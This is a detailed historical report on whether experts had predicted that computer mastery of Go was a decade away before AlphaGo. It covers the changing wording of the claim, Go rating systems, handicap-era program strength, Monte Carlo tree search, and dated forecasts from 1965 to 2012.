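# Did experts expect computer mastery of Go to be a decade away before AlphaGo?

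## The claim, and what would make it true

On 27 January 2016 Google announced that AlphaGo, a program from its London AI group DeepMind, had beaten a professional player of the board game Go. No computer had done so before in an even game on a full-size board. David Silver, who led the project, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote in *AlphaGo* (2016) that experts had predicted "at least another 10 years" before a computer could beat "one of the world's elite group of Go professionals". People have repeated the remark ever since as a standard example of experts underestimating AI. The ten-year claim is that, before AlphaGo, experts expected computers to need about another ten years to beat top Go professionals.

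Google published two posts that day under nearly the same title, but the sentence appears only in the one on the research blog, which both men signed. The version for Google's general blog, *AlphaGo* (Hassabis, 2016), gave a similar account but said only that earlier programs played "as well as amateurs". Neither post names an expert. The references are in the scientific paper, published in Nature on 28 January. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described a win over a professional without handicap as a feat "previously believed to be at least a decade away", and cited two academic surveys, from 2000 and 2002, and a Wired article from 2014.

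The same team published the post and the paper in the same week, but the two describe slightly different feats. The paper is about any human professional. The post's "elite group" could also mean professionals in general, and later in the post Silver and Hassabis call Fan Hui, whom AlphaGo beat, "an elite professional player". But most readers will take the phrase to mean the best professionals, who are much harder to beat.

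### How the wording changed, 2016 to 2026

Journalists repeated the figure at once. Reports on the announcement include MIT Technology Review's *Google's AI Masters the Game of Go a Decade Earlier Than Expected*, Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, Slate's *A computer, Google's AlphaGo, has beaten a human Go champion. What's next?* (2016) and CIO's *Naysayers forced to eat words as Google's AI masters ancient game* (2016). Cade Metz also reported on it in Wired, and Angela Guess excerpted his report for the site Dataversity. In March, on the eve of AlphaGo's match against the South Korean champion Lee Sedol, the news agency AFP ran a preview, *Game over?*, by Le Roux and Mollard (2016). A day later Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, posted a tweet, which the website Teslarati reproduced. CNA, an American research organisation, published its own version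 of the claim in 2017. DeepMind's later wordings appear on the undated Google DeepMind web page *AlphaGo* and in Hassabis's tenth-anniversary post, *From games to biology and beyond* (2026).

| Date | Source | Who expected it | The feat | How far off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2016 | Silver and Hassabis | "experts" | beating "one of the world's elite group of Go professionals" | "at least another 10 years" |
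| January 2016 | MIT Technology Review | headline: nobody named; text: "most Go players and game programmers" | headline: mastering Go; text: reaching "the standard of a human expert player" | headline: "a decade"; text: "several decades" |
| January 2016 | Scientific American | "many" | beating "a champion Go player" | "at least another 10 years" |
| January 2016 | Metz, in the excerpt by Guess | "many" | beating the best human players | "another decade" |
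| 28 January 2016 | Silver and colleagues | nobody named | beating a professional on the full board without handicap | "at least a decade" |
| 28 January 2016 | Slate | the makers of the Go program Crazy Stone | beating a top human player | "10 years", as a guess |
| 28 January 2016 | CIO | "anyone" | "mastering" Go | "roughly a decade" |
| 8 March 2016 | Le Roux and Mollard | nobody named | "mastery of the game" | "at least a decade" |
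| 9 March 2016 | Musk, in Teslarati | "many experts in the field" | "this", a win over Lee Sedol | "10 years" |
| 2017 | CNA | "most AI experts" | beating "the reigning world champion" | "15-20 years" |
| undated | Google DeepMind | "experts" | beating "a human Go world champion" | "a decade" |
| 10 March 2026 | Hassabis | "many experts" | beating "a world champion" | "a decade" |

Silver and Hassabis wrote "experts" without a qualifier, which suggests a general view in the field. Ten years later Hassabis wrote "many experts", which is a weaker claim. A single counterexample would disprove CIO's "anyone". Some of the variation comes from copying errors. Hoffman, in *Elon Musk Says Google Deepmind's Go Victory Is a 10-Year Jump*, quoted Musk's tweet without its first word, "Many". The paraphrase in Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* also omits the word, and it uses the phrase "top professional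 Go player", which is not in the tweet.

Later versions of the claim also describe a bigger feat. By January 2016 AlphaGo had beaten one European professional, and the wording in Nature fits that result exactly. Musk's "this" referred to a win over one of the best players alive, in the first game of a five-game match. DeepMind's later texts apply the same decade to the defeat of a world champion. Somebody who thinks no professional will lose to a computer for ten years must think the same of the world's best player, but somebody who gives the best player ten years may well expect an ordinary professional to lose in five.

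### Ranks, handicap stones and ratings

How much that difference matters depends on how far apart Go players are in strength, which they have unusually good ways of measuring. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Black moves first, so White receives compensation points, called komi (7.5 in AlphaGo's matches).

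Learners hold kyu ranks, which count down to 1 kyu as they improve. Strong amateurs hold dan ranks, which count up from 1 dan. Professionals have a separate dan scale, from 1 to 9, with much smaller steps. The two dan scales are easy to confuse. Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, was far stronger than the best programs before AlphaGo, which had reached 6 dan on the amateur scale.

When two amateurs of different rank play, the weaker one starts with extra stones on the board, roughly one for each rank between them. The number of handicap stones needed to make the game even therefore measures the gap in strength. By this measure, programs were still well short of the top players before AlphaGo. According to Wikipedia, Crazy Stone and its rival Zen had beaten 9-dan professionals, but with a handicap of four or five stones.

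Elo ratings put the same information on a numerical scale, where only the difference between two ratings matters. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the stronger player's expected share of wins is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A lead of 230 points gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.575)), or 79 per cent. Silver and colleagues took 230 points as roughly the gap between neighbouring amateur dan ranks, so a player two ranks ahead should win about 93 per cent of games.

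Their data also show how much handicap stones raise a program's rating. In a tournament among programs, Crazy Stone's rating rose from 1,929 to 2,526 when it received four stones in every game, and Zen's rose from 1,888 to 2,413. White kept the komi in those games, so four stones were equivalent to three free moves. Each free move therefore added about 200 points to Crazy Stone's rating and 175 to Zen's, a little less than one amateur rank.

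The ranks come from KGS, an online Go server where programs played against people and earned ranks in the same way. The ranks were public, so KGS is the main record of how strong programs were before 2016. Among the programs in the tournament, GnuGo, which uses older search methods, had reached 5 kyu on KGS; Pachi, an open-source program, had reached 2 dan; and Crazy Stone and Zen had reached 6 dan. These ranks may not exactly match the strength of the released programs, because the version that earned a rank on KGS was not always the one released.

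### AlphaGo's three matches

Fan Hui played AlphaGo behind closed doors in DeepMind's London office from 5 to 9 October 2015. He had won the European championship in 2013, 2014 and 2015 and had an Elo rating of 2,908, but Wikipedia, drawing on a Wired report, ranks him only 633rd in the world at the time. Each day they played one formal game, with an hour per player followed by three periods of 30 seconds, and one informal game with only the 30-second periods. AlphaGo won the formal games 5–0, the first by 2.5 points and the others by resignation. It won the informal games 3–2, losing those of 5 and 9 October. Fan had chosen the time controls, and both sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match. The commonly reported score of 5–0 is therefore correct, though a professional could still beat this version of AlphaGo in fast games.

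Lee Sedol was a much stronger opponent, a 9-dan professional with 18 international titles. He played AlphaGo in Seoul on 9, 10, 12, 13 and 15 March 2016, with two hours per player, and lost 4–1. He won the fourth game, the only human win among the 74 official games counted in Wikipedia's article on AlphaGo. Go has several international titles and no single world championship, and Ke Jie of China was ranked first in March 2016, but a headline in Science News' *Year in review* (2016) called Lee the "world champion", as many others did. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie 3–0 in Wuzhen on 23, 25 and 27 May 2017, when he was still ranked first.

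### Four parts that can be checked

Nobody can check "experts expected ten more years" as it stands, because it leaves open who the experts were, which of these results they had in mind, when they made their forecasts, and what horizon they gave (the time from a forecast's date to the date it names).

Several groups could be called experts. Go programmers knew how strong the programs were and how fast they had been improving. Go professionals knew what it takes to beat the best humans, but few of them followed the research. AI researchers in neighbouring fields knew something about the methods, and forecasting crowds and bettors put numbers on their opinions. We can't assume these groups agreed, and one well-placed person's estimate is not a consensus. Slate attributed the ten-year estimate to Crazy Stone's makers. On 28 January 2016 Alex Irpan, who had studied search methods for Go, traced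 Google's sentence through the coverage and found that Wired named Rémi Coulom, Crazy Stone's author.

This report judges the result mainly by two milestones. The first-professional milestone is a win over any professional in an even game on the full board, which AlphaGo achieved in October 2015. The top-player milestone is a win over one of the world's best in an even match, which it achieved in March 2016. Jonathan Schaeffer, the computer scientist who wrote the 2000 survey that the Nature paper cites, made the same distinction after the Fan Hui match, when he reserved "the real achievement" for a game against someone in the "true top echelon".

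Suppose someone had written on 1 January 2011 that computers would not beat the masters of Go for another five years, until 1 January 2016. If "masters" means professionals, the forecast was wrong, because Fan Hui lost almost three months before that date. If it means players like Lee Sedol, the forecast was right by a little over two months, and if it means the top-ranked player, by more than a year. With a longer forecast, the five months between the Fan Hui and Lee Sedol matches matter less, but there is a risk of quoting an estimate about Lee Sedol as though it were about Fan Hui.

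A forecast of ten years can also be either a minimum or a best guess. "At least ten years" rules out a win in year three, while "about ten years", as a best guess, leaves a fair chance of one. Someone who gives a ten per cent chance of a win within two years and an even chance within ten has not said that a win is ten years away, though a headline might report it that way. Later versions of the claim tend to omit the "at least". The number also varies, even within the MIT Technology Review article, which has a decade in its headline and several decades in its text.

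Whether a forecast of "a decade" was right depends on when it was made. The word "another" in the post by Silver and Hassabis implies a recent forecast, and Metz wrote of a belief that people held "as recently as last year". But two of the three references in Nature are from 2000 and 2002. A forecast of "at least a decade" made in 2002 would have been correct, since AlphaGo's win came in 2015. Estimates that people recalled only after the news carry less weight than dated ones, even when they are candid. For example, the Go programmer Anders Kierulf (2016) wrote in *Google's AlphaGo Beats Professional Go Player*, on the day of the announcement, that he had expected "at least five years", and more likely ten. Forecasts from the autumn and winter of 2015 also need care, because DeepMind held back the Fan Hui result until the Nature paper was ready. Between 9 October and 27 January, outsiders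 who gave a date for the first win over a professional were forecasting something that had already happened.

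## Forecasts made while programs were weak, 1965 to 2005

Hafner reported in *In an Ancient Game, Computing's Future* (New York Times, 2002) that no Go program played better than a casual human player. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, five years earlier. The longest forecasts about Go date from this period, and most of them are based on a comparison with chess.

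People made that comparison long before computers could play either game well. In *The Mystery of Go*, a New Scientist article, Good (1965) expected a reasonable game of Go to be "even more difficult" to program than one of chess. A programmer would have to turn the principles of good strategy into exact quantities or design a program that learned. Experienced players often could not explain why one move was better than another, and Good saw "hardly any progress" in putting their judgments into numbers. He did not predict when computers might play well.

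### Why the chess method failed

A chess program looks ahead by trying each legal move, each reply and each reply to that, down to some depth. It then scores the resulting positions with a formula called an evaluation function and picks the move that leads to the best score the opponent cannot prevent. If the search is deep enough, the program can play very well with a crude formula that counts a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, with adjustments for where the pieces stand.

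The search grows much faster in Go than in chess. *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), George Johnson's New York Times article published two months after Deep Blue's win, gives the average number of legal moves as about 35 in chess and 200 in Go. Looking four moves ahead therefore involves 1.5 million positions in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. Looking fourteen moves ahead, a Go program would still face some ten thousand trillion positions after discarding the unpromising lines. A machine as fast as Deep Blue, which analysed 200 million positions per second, would need a year and a half to choose a single move.

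But computers were getting faster, so the size of the search alone could not justify a forecast of a century. Cutting a year and a half to three minutes takes about 18 doublings of speed, which at one doubling every two years is 36 years from 1997, or 2033. Michael Reiss, the author of the program Go4++, told Hafner more pessimistically that a Go computer would need 30,000 years to look as far ahead as Deep Blue could in three seconds. Closing that gap takes about 38 doublings, which at the same rate would take until 2078.

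Even then the program would have had no good way to score the positions at the end of its search. *Computer Go* (Bouzy and Cazenave, 2001), a survey by two researchers who wrote Go programs, called the function that does this scoring, the evaluation function, "undoubtedly the biggest obstacle". The obvious formula gives Black a point for every intersection he occupies or surrounds and subtracts one for each of White's. It works only when the players have filled in enough of the board to settle every intersection. People stop long before that, after about 250 moves, because both players can see which groups of stones are doomed. Bouzy and Cazenave estimated that play would have to continue to about move 720 before the formula became reliable, and no search could reach that far.

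To score an earlier position, a program had to imitate human judgment. Bouzy and Cazenave's program, Indigo, joined stones into groups, determined which groups were dead, assigned those to the opponent, and repeated this until it found no more dead groups, then counted the score. One mistake about a large group could make the total badly wrong, and determining whether two stones were connected could take a small search. This made evaluation slow. Anders Kierulf told Hafner that by the middle of a game most Go programs could evaluate only a couple of dozen positions per second, while a typical chess program managed about 300,000.

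Small boards help separate the difficulty of searching a large tree from that of evaluating positions. The search tree needed to solve Go on a 9-by-9 board is smaller than the one for chess, about 10^85 positions against 10^123, yet programs were still weak there compared with people. Bouzy and Cazenave concluded that the evaluation function was the problem. They rejected the objection that programmers had neglected the small board, although they noted a lack of 9-by-9 competitions.

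Their survey also described a method that avoids the problem by playing random games to the end, where the simple count works. In 2001 a very simple program of this kind could beat much more complex ones on the 9-by-9 board. Starting in 2006, researchers developed the idea into Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS).

### Strength in handicap stones

The prizes offered to programs for beating human players are the best record of how weak the programs were. Between 1985 and 2000, a Taiwanese foundation set up by Ing Chang-ki sponsored a yearly tournament for Go programs, the Ing Cup. The winner could then play a challenge match against young trainee professionals, typically in their early teens and about as strong as a European amateur 6 dan. According to Nick Wedd's site computer-go.info, a program earned 100,000 Taiwanese dollars for winning two games out of three with 17 handicap stones. The prizes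 rose as the handicap fell, up to 40 million (about US$1.4 million) for winning four games out of seven without a handicap.

| Year | Program | Handicap stones | Opponents | Program's wins–losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Goliath | 17 | a 16-year-old 6 dan | 0–1 |
| 1991 | Goliath | 17 | three young 5 dans | 3–0 |
| 1991 | Goliath | 15 | three young 5 dans | 0–3 |
| 1993 | Handtalk | 15 | three 12-year-old 3 dans | 1–2 |
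| 1994 | Go Intellect | 15 | three top youth players | 0–3 |
| 1995 | Handtalk | 15 | youth champions aged nine and ten | 2–1 |
| 1995 | Handtalk | 13 | the same | 2–1 |
| 1996 | Handtalk | 11 | three young players | 0–3 |
| 1997 | Handtalk | 11 | three trainees | 2–1 |
| 1998 | The Many Faces of Go | 9 | three trainees | 0–3 |
| 1999 | Go4++ | 9 | three trainees | 0–3 |
| 2000 | Wulu | 9 | three trainees | 0–3 |

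Go Intellect lost all three of its challenge games in 1994. *Computer Go 1988, 1994 and 2000* recounts that it won that year's tournament on a tiebreak, after finishing with five wins, as did Handtalk and The Many Faces of Go. When the offer expired in 2000, the foundation had paid out 700,000 Taiwanese dollars for these challenges, less than one per cent of the total on the list.

These results probably overstate the programs' strength, because most of the opponents had played them little or not at all. According to Wedd's site, someone who keeps playing the same program can improve by nine stones or more against it. Handtalk's win with a 13-stone handicap against players of about 6 dan suggests a strength of roughly 8 kyu. But in 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, a 5-kyu amateur who had spent many games studying its weaknesses, beat it after giving it a 17-stone handicap, which suggests about 22 kyu.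 (Gailly played the commercial version, which may have been weaker.) Handtalk also held a Japanese 3-kyu diploma, earned by beating human players after a tournament.

In August 1998, Martin Müller, a Go programmer and 6-dan amateur, gave The Many Faces of Go a 29-stone handicap and won by six points. The program won the Ing Cup a few months later. In *Two Representative Computer Go Games*, Müller (2001) judged most of its moves "quite reasonable". Its main fault was fighting a stronger player on even terms when slow, safe moves would have protected its lead. A more cautious program might have done better, but Müller noted that the professional Janice Kim had beaten Handtalk at a similar handicap.

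### A hundred years, many decades, 2035

Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a fan of Go, made the best-known forecast of the period in Johnson's article of 29 July 1997. "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go," he told The New York Times, "maybe even longer." He did not say which humans he meant. His argument was about the programs of the time, all of which he said a reasonably intelligent person could beat within a few months of taking up the game.

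Johnson also quoted people who wrote Go programs, and none of them gave a date. David Fotland, the author of The Many Faces of Go, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless" for Go and said a program had to "play smart like a person". Chen Zhixing, a retired chemistry professor who had spent six years on Handtalk, spoke about the beauty of Go's patterns. The only hint of a forecast from programmers is Johnson's closing joke that they hoped the Ing Foundation would extend its offer "for another century or two".

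Five years later the programmers were still pessimistic and vague. Reiss thought it unlikely that a computer would thrash a strong human player "any time soon", in Hafner's paraphrase. He imagined that Go would remain "a juicy problem that people talk about for many decades to come". This is the longest horizon from a Go programmer in either article, but it concerns how long the problem would stay interesting, which could be well after a program had beaten a professional. Fotland saw only incremental improvement since 1997 and no breakthroughs.

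David Levy, an expert on computer games and a former Scottish chess champion, named specific years in his forecasts. His forecasts about chess had a good record. In 1968 he bet £500 that he would not lose a match to a computer within ten years, and he won the bet. He later picked 1997 as the year a program would first beat a reigning world champion. For Go, he predicted that no program would win a match against a professional by 1994, and from then on he told "anyone who would listen" that programs would not reach world-champion level until about 2035.

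The 1994 forecast, about when a program would first beat a professional, was right by 21 years, but the later one, about beating a top player, was wrong by 19. Levy's reasons, given in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, were the number of possible moves and the inability of strong players to explain what they meant by "better shape". He had thought that programmers could not make rapid progress if experts could not put their knowledge into words. He admitted that he had been wrong and said he had not bet on the forecast. He wrote this in early 2016, after the Fan Hui result, so it is a recollection.

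### The year 2100

Hut's remark resurfaced after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. Tech Insider (2016) wrote that AI experts had thought it "could take until the year 2100, if not longer" for a computer to beat a human at Go. Its source was Johnson's article, and the only forecast it quoted from there was Hut's. A hundred years from 1997 is 2097, which Tech Insider presumably rounded to 2100.

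The "AI experts" were one astrophysicist, Hut, who liked Go. His opinion still had some value, because he knew the game and was right about how weak the programs were. But the plural suggests a survey, and the source was one remark to a reporter. An earlier magazine article, which Wei quoted in *Notch one more for computers*, had also left Hut out and attributed the hundred-year estimate to the New York Times itself.

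The best argument in Tech Insider's favour comes from Johnson. In an April 2016 article, *To Beat Go Champion, Google's Program Needed a Human Army*, which the Deccan Herald reprinted, he called Hut's view "the prevailing wisdom" of 1997. Hut told him, "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction." Johnson had interviewed several people in the field, so his impression is some evidence, but he was recalling it almost twenty years later and may have meant only that everyone expected a long wait.

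### Were such long horizons reasonable?

In July 1997, extrapolating from the Ing results would have suggested that computer mastery of Go was one or two decades away. Programs had won with 17 stones in 1991 and with 13 in 1995, a gain of one stone a year. At that rate they would play the trainees even in about 2008 and catch up with the top professionals some years later. Handtalk's win with 11 stones in November 1997 matched this rate exactly.

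There were good reasons to distrust the trend line. Each point is a three-game match, and the opponents ranged from nine-year-olds to a 16-year-old. The 29-stone game suggested that the programs were weaker than their results. Progress then seemed to stop. The trend implied that a program would win with nine stones in 1999, but the champions of 1998, 1999 and 2000 lost all nine of their games at that handicap. A forecaster in 2002 therefore had better grounds for pessimism than Hut had in 1997.

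Past forecasts about chess were little help either. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would surpass humans at chess within ten years, but it took forty. Kasparov erred in the other direction. Bouzy and Cazenave recall that in 1988 he claimed no computer had a chance of beating him before 2000. He lost to one in 1997.

Expecting a wait of more than ten years was therefore sensible in 1997, and correct, since the milestone of beating a professional was 18 years away. A forecast of a hundred years was much harder to justify, because the handicap results and the simplest calculation from computer speed both implied shorter waits. Hut's observation that a beginner could soon beat the programs is weak evidence of how fast they would improve. Levy's forecast of 2035 is easier to defend, because it referred to beating the world champion and allowed for slow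 progress.

Several people had a fair idea of what a better method might be, but nobody could estimate when someone would find it. Good had mentioned a learning program in 1965. Fotland told Hafner in 2002 that the only way to write a strong Go program in the long run was to have it learn from its own mistakes, and that "no one knows how to do that yet". Reiss, an expert in neural networks, already had an idea for a program that would learn by analysing professional games, but he had not pursued it because it would have left him no time to update Go4++.

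## Monte Carlo tree search and shorter forecasts, 2006 to 2013

Go programs began to improve again because of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which did not involve the learning that Fotland and Reiss had hoped for. In 2006 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, described one form of MCTS, which chooses moves by playing out large numbers of random games. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a related form the same year, and a French team built another into a program called MoGo.

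### How the method works

An MCTS program starts from the current position and gradually builds a tree of the positions that could follow. For each position, the program stores how many random games have passed through that position and how many of those games the program won. It repeats four steps (selection, expansion, simulation and back-propagation) until its time runs out.

Suppose the program has Black and is choosing between three moves. After ten random games it has won four of the six that began with move A, one of the two that began with B and neither of the two that began with C. Selection means choosing which move to examine next. Two games are too few to judge B by, so the program should not simply stay with A, but dividing the games equally would waste most of them on bad moves. Kocsis and Szepesvári's rule, known as UCT, picks the move with the highest value of

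*w*/*n* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*)

where *n* is the number of games that began with the move, *w* is how many of those the program won, *N* is the number of games from the position altogether, and *c* is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves that the program has rarely tried. With *c* = 1, A scores 0.67 + 0.62 = 1.29, B scores 0.50 + 1.07 = 1.57 and C scores 0 + 1.07 = 1.07. The program therefore selects B. It applies the same rule to White's replies, this time counting White's wins, and continues down the tree until it reaches a position where it has not yet tried every move.

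There it adds one new position to the tree (expansion), say the one after an untried White reply to B. From the new position it plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends, then counts the score (simulation). Suppose Black loses. The program adds one game and no win to the record of every position on the path (back-propagation), so B now has one win in three games. It does not store the random moves. B's score falls to 1.23 and A's rises to 1.30, so the next game will begin with A. If Black had won, B would have scored 1.56, and the program would have tried it again.

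When time runs out, the program has to choose a move. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), who worked on the Go program Fuego, compared a move that had won 7 of 10 games with one that had won 65,000 of 100,000. The second has a lower win rate but is a safer choice, so programs usually play the move with the most wins.

This procedure made the hand-written evaluation function unnecessary. The program judges a position by the share of random games it wins from there, and it needs only the rules to play those games to the end and score them. Both sides play equally badly in these games, so the side with the better position tends to win more often.

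Random games can still give misleading results. If Black makes a threat that White can answer in only one way, a random White player will usually miss the answer, and the threat will look better than it is. The tree corrects this mistake because, as results accumulate, the selection rule sends more and more games through White's one good answer, and Black's winning percentage falls. The simple random-game programs of 2001 could not make this correction.

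In practice the programs did use some knowledge of Go. Schaeffer and Müller's group made the "random" moves less random, for instance by having the program rescue stones that were about to be captured and giving it a list of good replies to small patterns of stones. Ball (2012), in *Computers are very good at the game of Go*, wrote that Zen had almost no knowledge of strong play, but a reader, Matthew Woodcraft, corrected him in the comments, writing that Zen used many patterns and had special code for several kinds of fight.

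The most important change for forecasters was that programs now benefited from faster computers. According to computer-go.info, the best programs before 2006 had gained little from extra speed because their algorithms scaled badly. With MCTS, a faster machine could play more random games and get better estimates, so it made more sense to base forecasts on the growth of computer power.

Programs soon did better against professionals. In 2008 MoGo, running on an 800-node supercomputer, beat an 8-dan professional with nine handicap stones. On 22 August 2009 Fuego beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's top players, in an even game on the 9-by-9 board. Programs still needed a handicap against professionals on the full board.

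### Hsu's forecast of 2007

In October 2007 Feng-Hsiung Hsu, one of the people who had built Deep Blue, argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that "a world-champion-level Go machine can be built within 10 years". Hsu, then at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, was an authority on game-playing machines but an outsider among Go programmers. He knew that they disagreed with him, and wrote that all the leading ones belittled the brute-force search that had worked in chess.

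Hsu first argued that a program could search Go without examining every move. With alpha-beta pruning, it drops a move as soon as it finds that another must be better. This reduces the effective number of choices per turn to about its square root, or from 38 to about 6 in chess. With a second technique, the program checks whether a player would still be doing well after passing a turn, and if so cuts the search short. Hsu estimated that the two together reduce the number of choices to about its fourth root, which is around four in Go, where 200 or more moves are available. A machine as fast as Deep Blue could then look 12 moves ahead in Go, as Deep Blue had done in chess.

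The program would still have to evaluate the positions it reached. Hsu thought each evaluation might require searching a thousand to a million extra positions, provided the program could store the outcome of a local fight and reuse it elsewhere in the search. He planned to supply the extra computation with faster hardware. A modern chip could be 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue. Using 480 such chips together would multiply the speed by 100, and ten years of progress in chip-making would multiply it by another 100, for a total of a million times Deep Blue's speed. Hsu's "gut feeling" was that a much slower machine, searching a trillion positions per second, would be enough.

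Hsu's forecast was right, since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol eight years and five months after the article appeared, and beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, with about five months of the decade left. But AlphaGo combined MCTS with neural networks instead of using the brute-force search Hsu had proposed. Silver and Hassabis wrote that traditional brute-force methods "don't have a chance in Go". *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, an undated reply to Hsu, had already objected that Monte Carlo methods were the most promising direction.

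Because the method was wrong, the accurate date is weak evidence for Hsu's argument. He had also written only that such a machine *could* be built, and he was recruiting students to work on it. Still, a well-known expert had publicly given a ten-year horizon for beating the world's best player. His ten years began in 2007, so his forecast is not evidence that experts in 2015 expected to wait another ten.

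### The $1,000 bet

A 1997 bet tested a more modest forecast. Darren Cook, a software developer who did research on computer Go, had asked programmers and others when a program would reach 1 dan and when one would beat the world champion. John Tromp, a Dutch researcher who then played at 1 kyu, thought the answers were too optimistic and wondered whether people would give the same answers with $1,000 at stake. He offered to bet that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011, and Cook accepted.

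computer-go.info puts the strongest programs of 1997 at about 1 kyu. If that were right, 1 dan would have been only one rank away. But the estimate is hard to square with Handtalk's loss to a 5-kyu player who gave it 17 stones, and Tromp's caution looks sensible.

The match took place in London in the last days of December 2010. Tromp had by then become a European 2 dan, so the computer's task was harder than it would have been in 1997. The two men planned seven games, with 90 minutes per player plus overtime, and considered $5,000 a reasonable limit on the value of Cook's hardware. Cook could use a remote computer for the last five games. Tromp won the match by beating The Many Faces of Go in the first four games. In a forum poll attached to *The Shodan Go Bet* (2010), 22 of 36 voters had expected Tromp to win and 7 had chosen the computer.

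Tromp did not have to face the strongest program, Zen, because its developer did not want to enter. Zen had reached 3 dan on KGS in 2009, which suggested that it should beat him. Tromp could also train against his opponent and learn its weaknesses, which most people who played a program on KGS could not do.

Tromp played Zen in January 2012 and lost 3–1. Players in the forum thread *Rerun of the Tromp-Taylor bet* said that Zen threw away a big lead in the first game, and that Tromp, who started each game at eight in the evening, may have been tired by the last one. Even so, he had won the original bet with at most about a year to spare. He had been right on that occasion to doubt other people's optimism about Go programs. But Tromp was a European 2 dan, far below professional level, and neither match was about how soon a program would beat a professional.

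### What players and programmers expected in 2012

Two months later Zen played Takemiya Masaki, a 9-dan professional and former star. It won by 11 points with five handicap stones and then, on 17 March, by 20 points with four, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Zen Computer Go Program Beats Takemiya With Just 4 Stones* (2012). Takemiya said, "I had no idea that computer go had come this far," according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*.

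That month Ingo Althöfer, a German mathematician interested in computer games, asked players in a thread called *Provocative Question* on the forum Life in 19x19 when a professional would first accept a handicap from a program, and when one would lose despite the handicap. He also asked when the same things would happen to the world's best players. All of these would require a stronger program than winning an even game would. A player called Laman added a question about even games and answered it himself.

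The table also includes two earlier guesses, one from yoyoma's 2011 thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS* and the other from the thread about Tromp's rematch.

| Player | Date | Feat | How far off |
|---|---|---|---|
| palapiku | 2011 | "better-than-human play" | "maybe 10 years" |
| Magicwand | January 2012 | beating Magicwand | more than 20 years |
| RBerenguel (KGS 5 kyu) | March 2012 | a professional accepts a handicap | at least about 5 years |
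| RBerenguel | March 2012 | a professional loses despite a handicap | 6–7 years |
| RBerenguel | March 2012 | one of the strongest players accepts two stones | "maybe in 10 years" |
| Laman (KGS 1 dan) | March 2012 | beating a professional in an even game | about 10 years |
| pookpooi | March 2012 | reaching 9 dan on KGS | before 2020 |

Laman came closest to the ten-year claim, guessing that a program would first beat a professional without a handicap in about ten years. AlphaGo did it in a little over three and a half. RBerenguel was less pessimistic. A program is already stronger than a professional who needs a handicap against it, so his first answer implies that programs might overtake some professionals around 2017. Likewise, if the best players needed two-stone handicaps in ten years, programs would have passed them earlier.

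These were quick guesses by amateurs, and nobody had asked them for a range or a probability. But they show that Go players were already saying "ten years" before Coulom gave Wired a similar estimate in 2014, and that players who gave the same number could mean quite different achievements.

The thread includes specialists' views only at second hand. One player said he had trouble understanding how MCTS could ever reach top professional level. Althöfer replied that several MCTS programmers had told him two years earlier, and again one year earlier, that they expected the method to hit a limit "rather soon". He had believed them, but after Zen's results he no longer knew what to expect. He did not name the programmers or say how strong they thought programs would get. If his account is accurate, MCTS surprised some of its own programmers years before AlphaGo.

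They may have been right about MCTS on its own. No program had beaten a professional in an even game on the full board before AlphaGo, which combined MCTS with neural networks. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in July 2014 that progress had been slower over the past few years. They still believed programs would "eventually" match the best human players, but gave no date.

In 2012 the forum member gowan thought that solid professional strength would require a new approach, because nobody had a good way to evaluate positions. Another player, uPWarrior, objected that a computer doesn't have to understand Go and only has to pick the best moves. Both were partly right, since AlphaGo used a new way of evaluating positions, its value network, but nobody had to write human understanding of the game into it.

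Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from the rewards their actions bring, knew about the same gap. A chapter on the field's future in a 2012 book said that programs using MCTS were the best at games like Go. Reinforcement learning could "hardly be employed well" there because it was so difficult to learn an accurate value function, a formula that estimates how good a position is. The chapter recommended looking for new methods to learn an accurate value function that could still evaluate positions quickly. It did not forecast when computers would master Go, but it described an important missing part about three years before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui.

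### The show of hands at the Turing centenary

The best-known forecast of 2012 came from people who knew much less about Go programs. On 15 and 16 June the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which gives the Turing Award, held a conference in San Francisco to mark the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. According to the society's magazine, Communications of the ACM, 33 of the 39 living winners of the award attended, along with about 1,050 other people. During one panel someone asked when a computer would "crack" Go, and the audience answered by a show of hands. One man chose less than ten years, and the others laughed.

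Ken Thompson, the creator of Unix and a pioneer of computer chess, had answered the question first. He recalled a computer chess championship around 1980, where most participants had predicted that a program would beat the world champion the next year or within five years. Thompson called this far too optimistic and said he had predicted 2011. Deep Blue won in 1997, about fourteen years before Thompson's date and twelve to sixteen years after the optimists' dates. "You just can't predict never," he said, but for Go he would predict "way, way out".

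The questioner then said he would count down from 100 years in steps of ten. According to a partial transcript made by viewers of the recording, he estimated that about 4 per cent of the audience had a hand up at 90 years. More hands went up at 50, and a fair number at ten. After the call for less than ten years, the one man left, who gave his first name as Alan, pointed to recent progress in areas such as the analysis of facial expressions.

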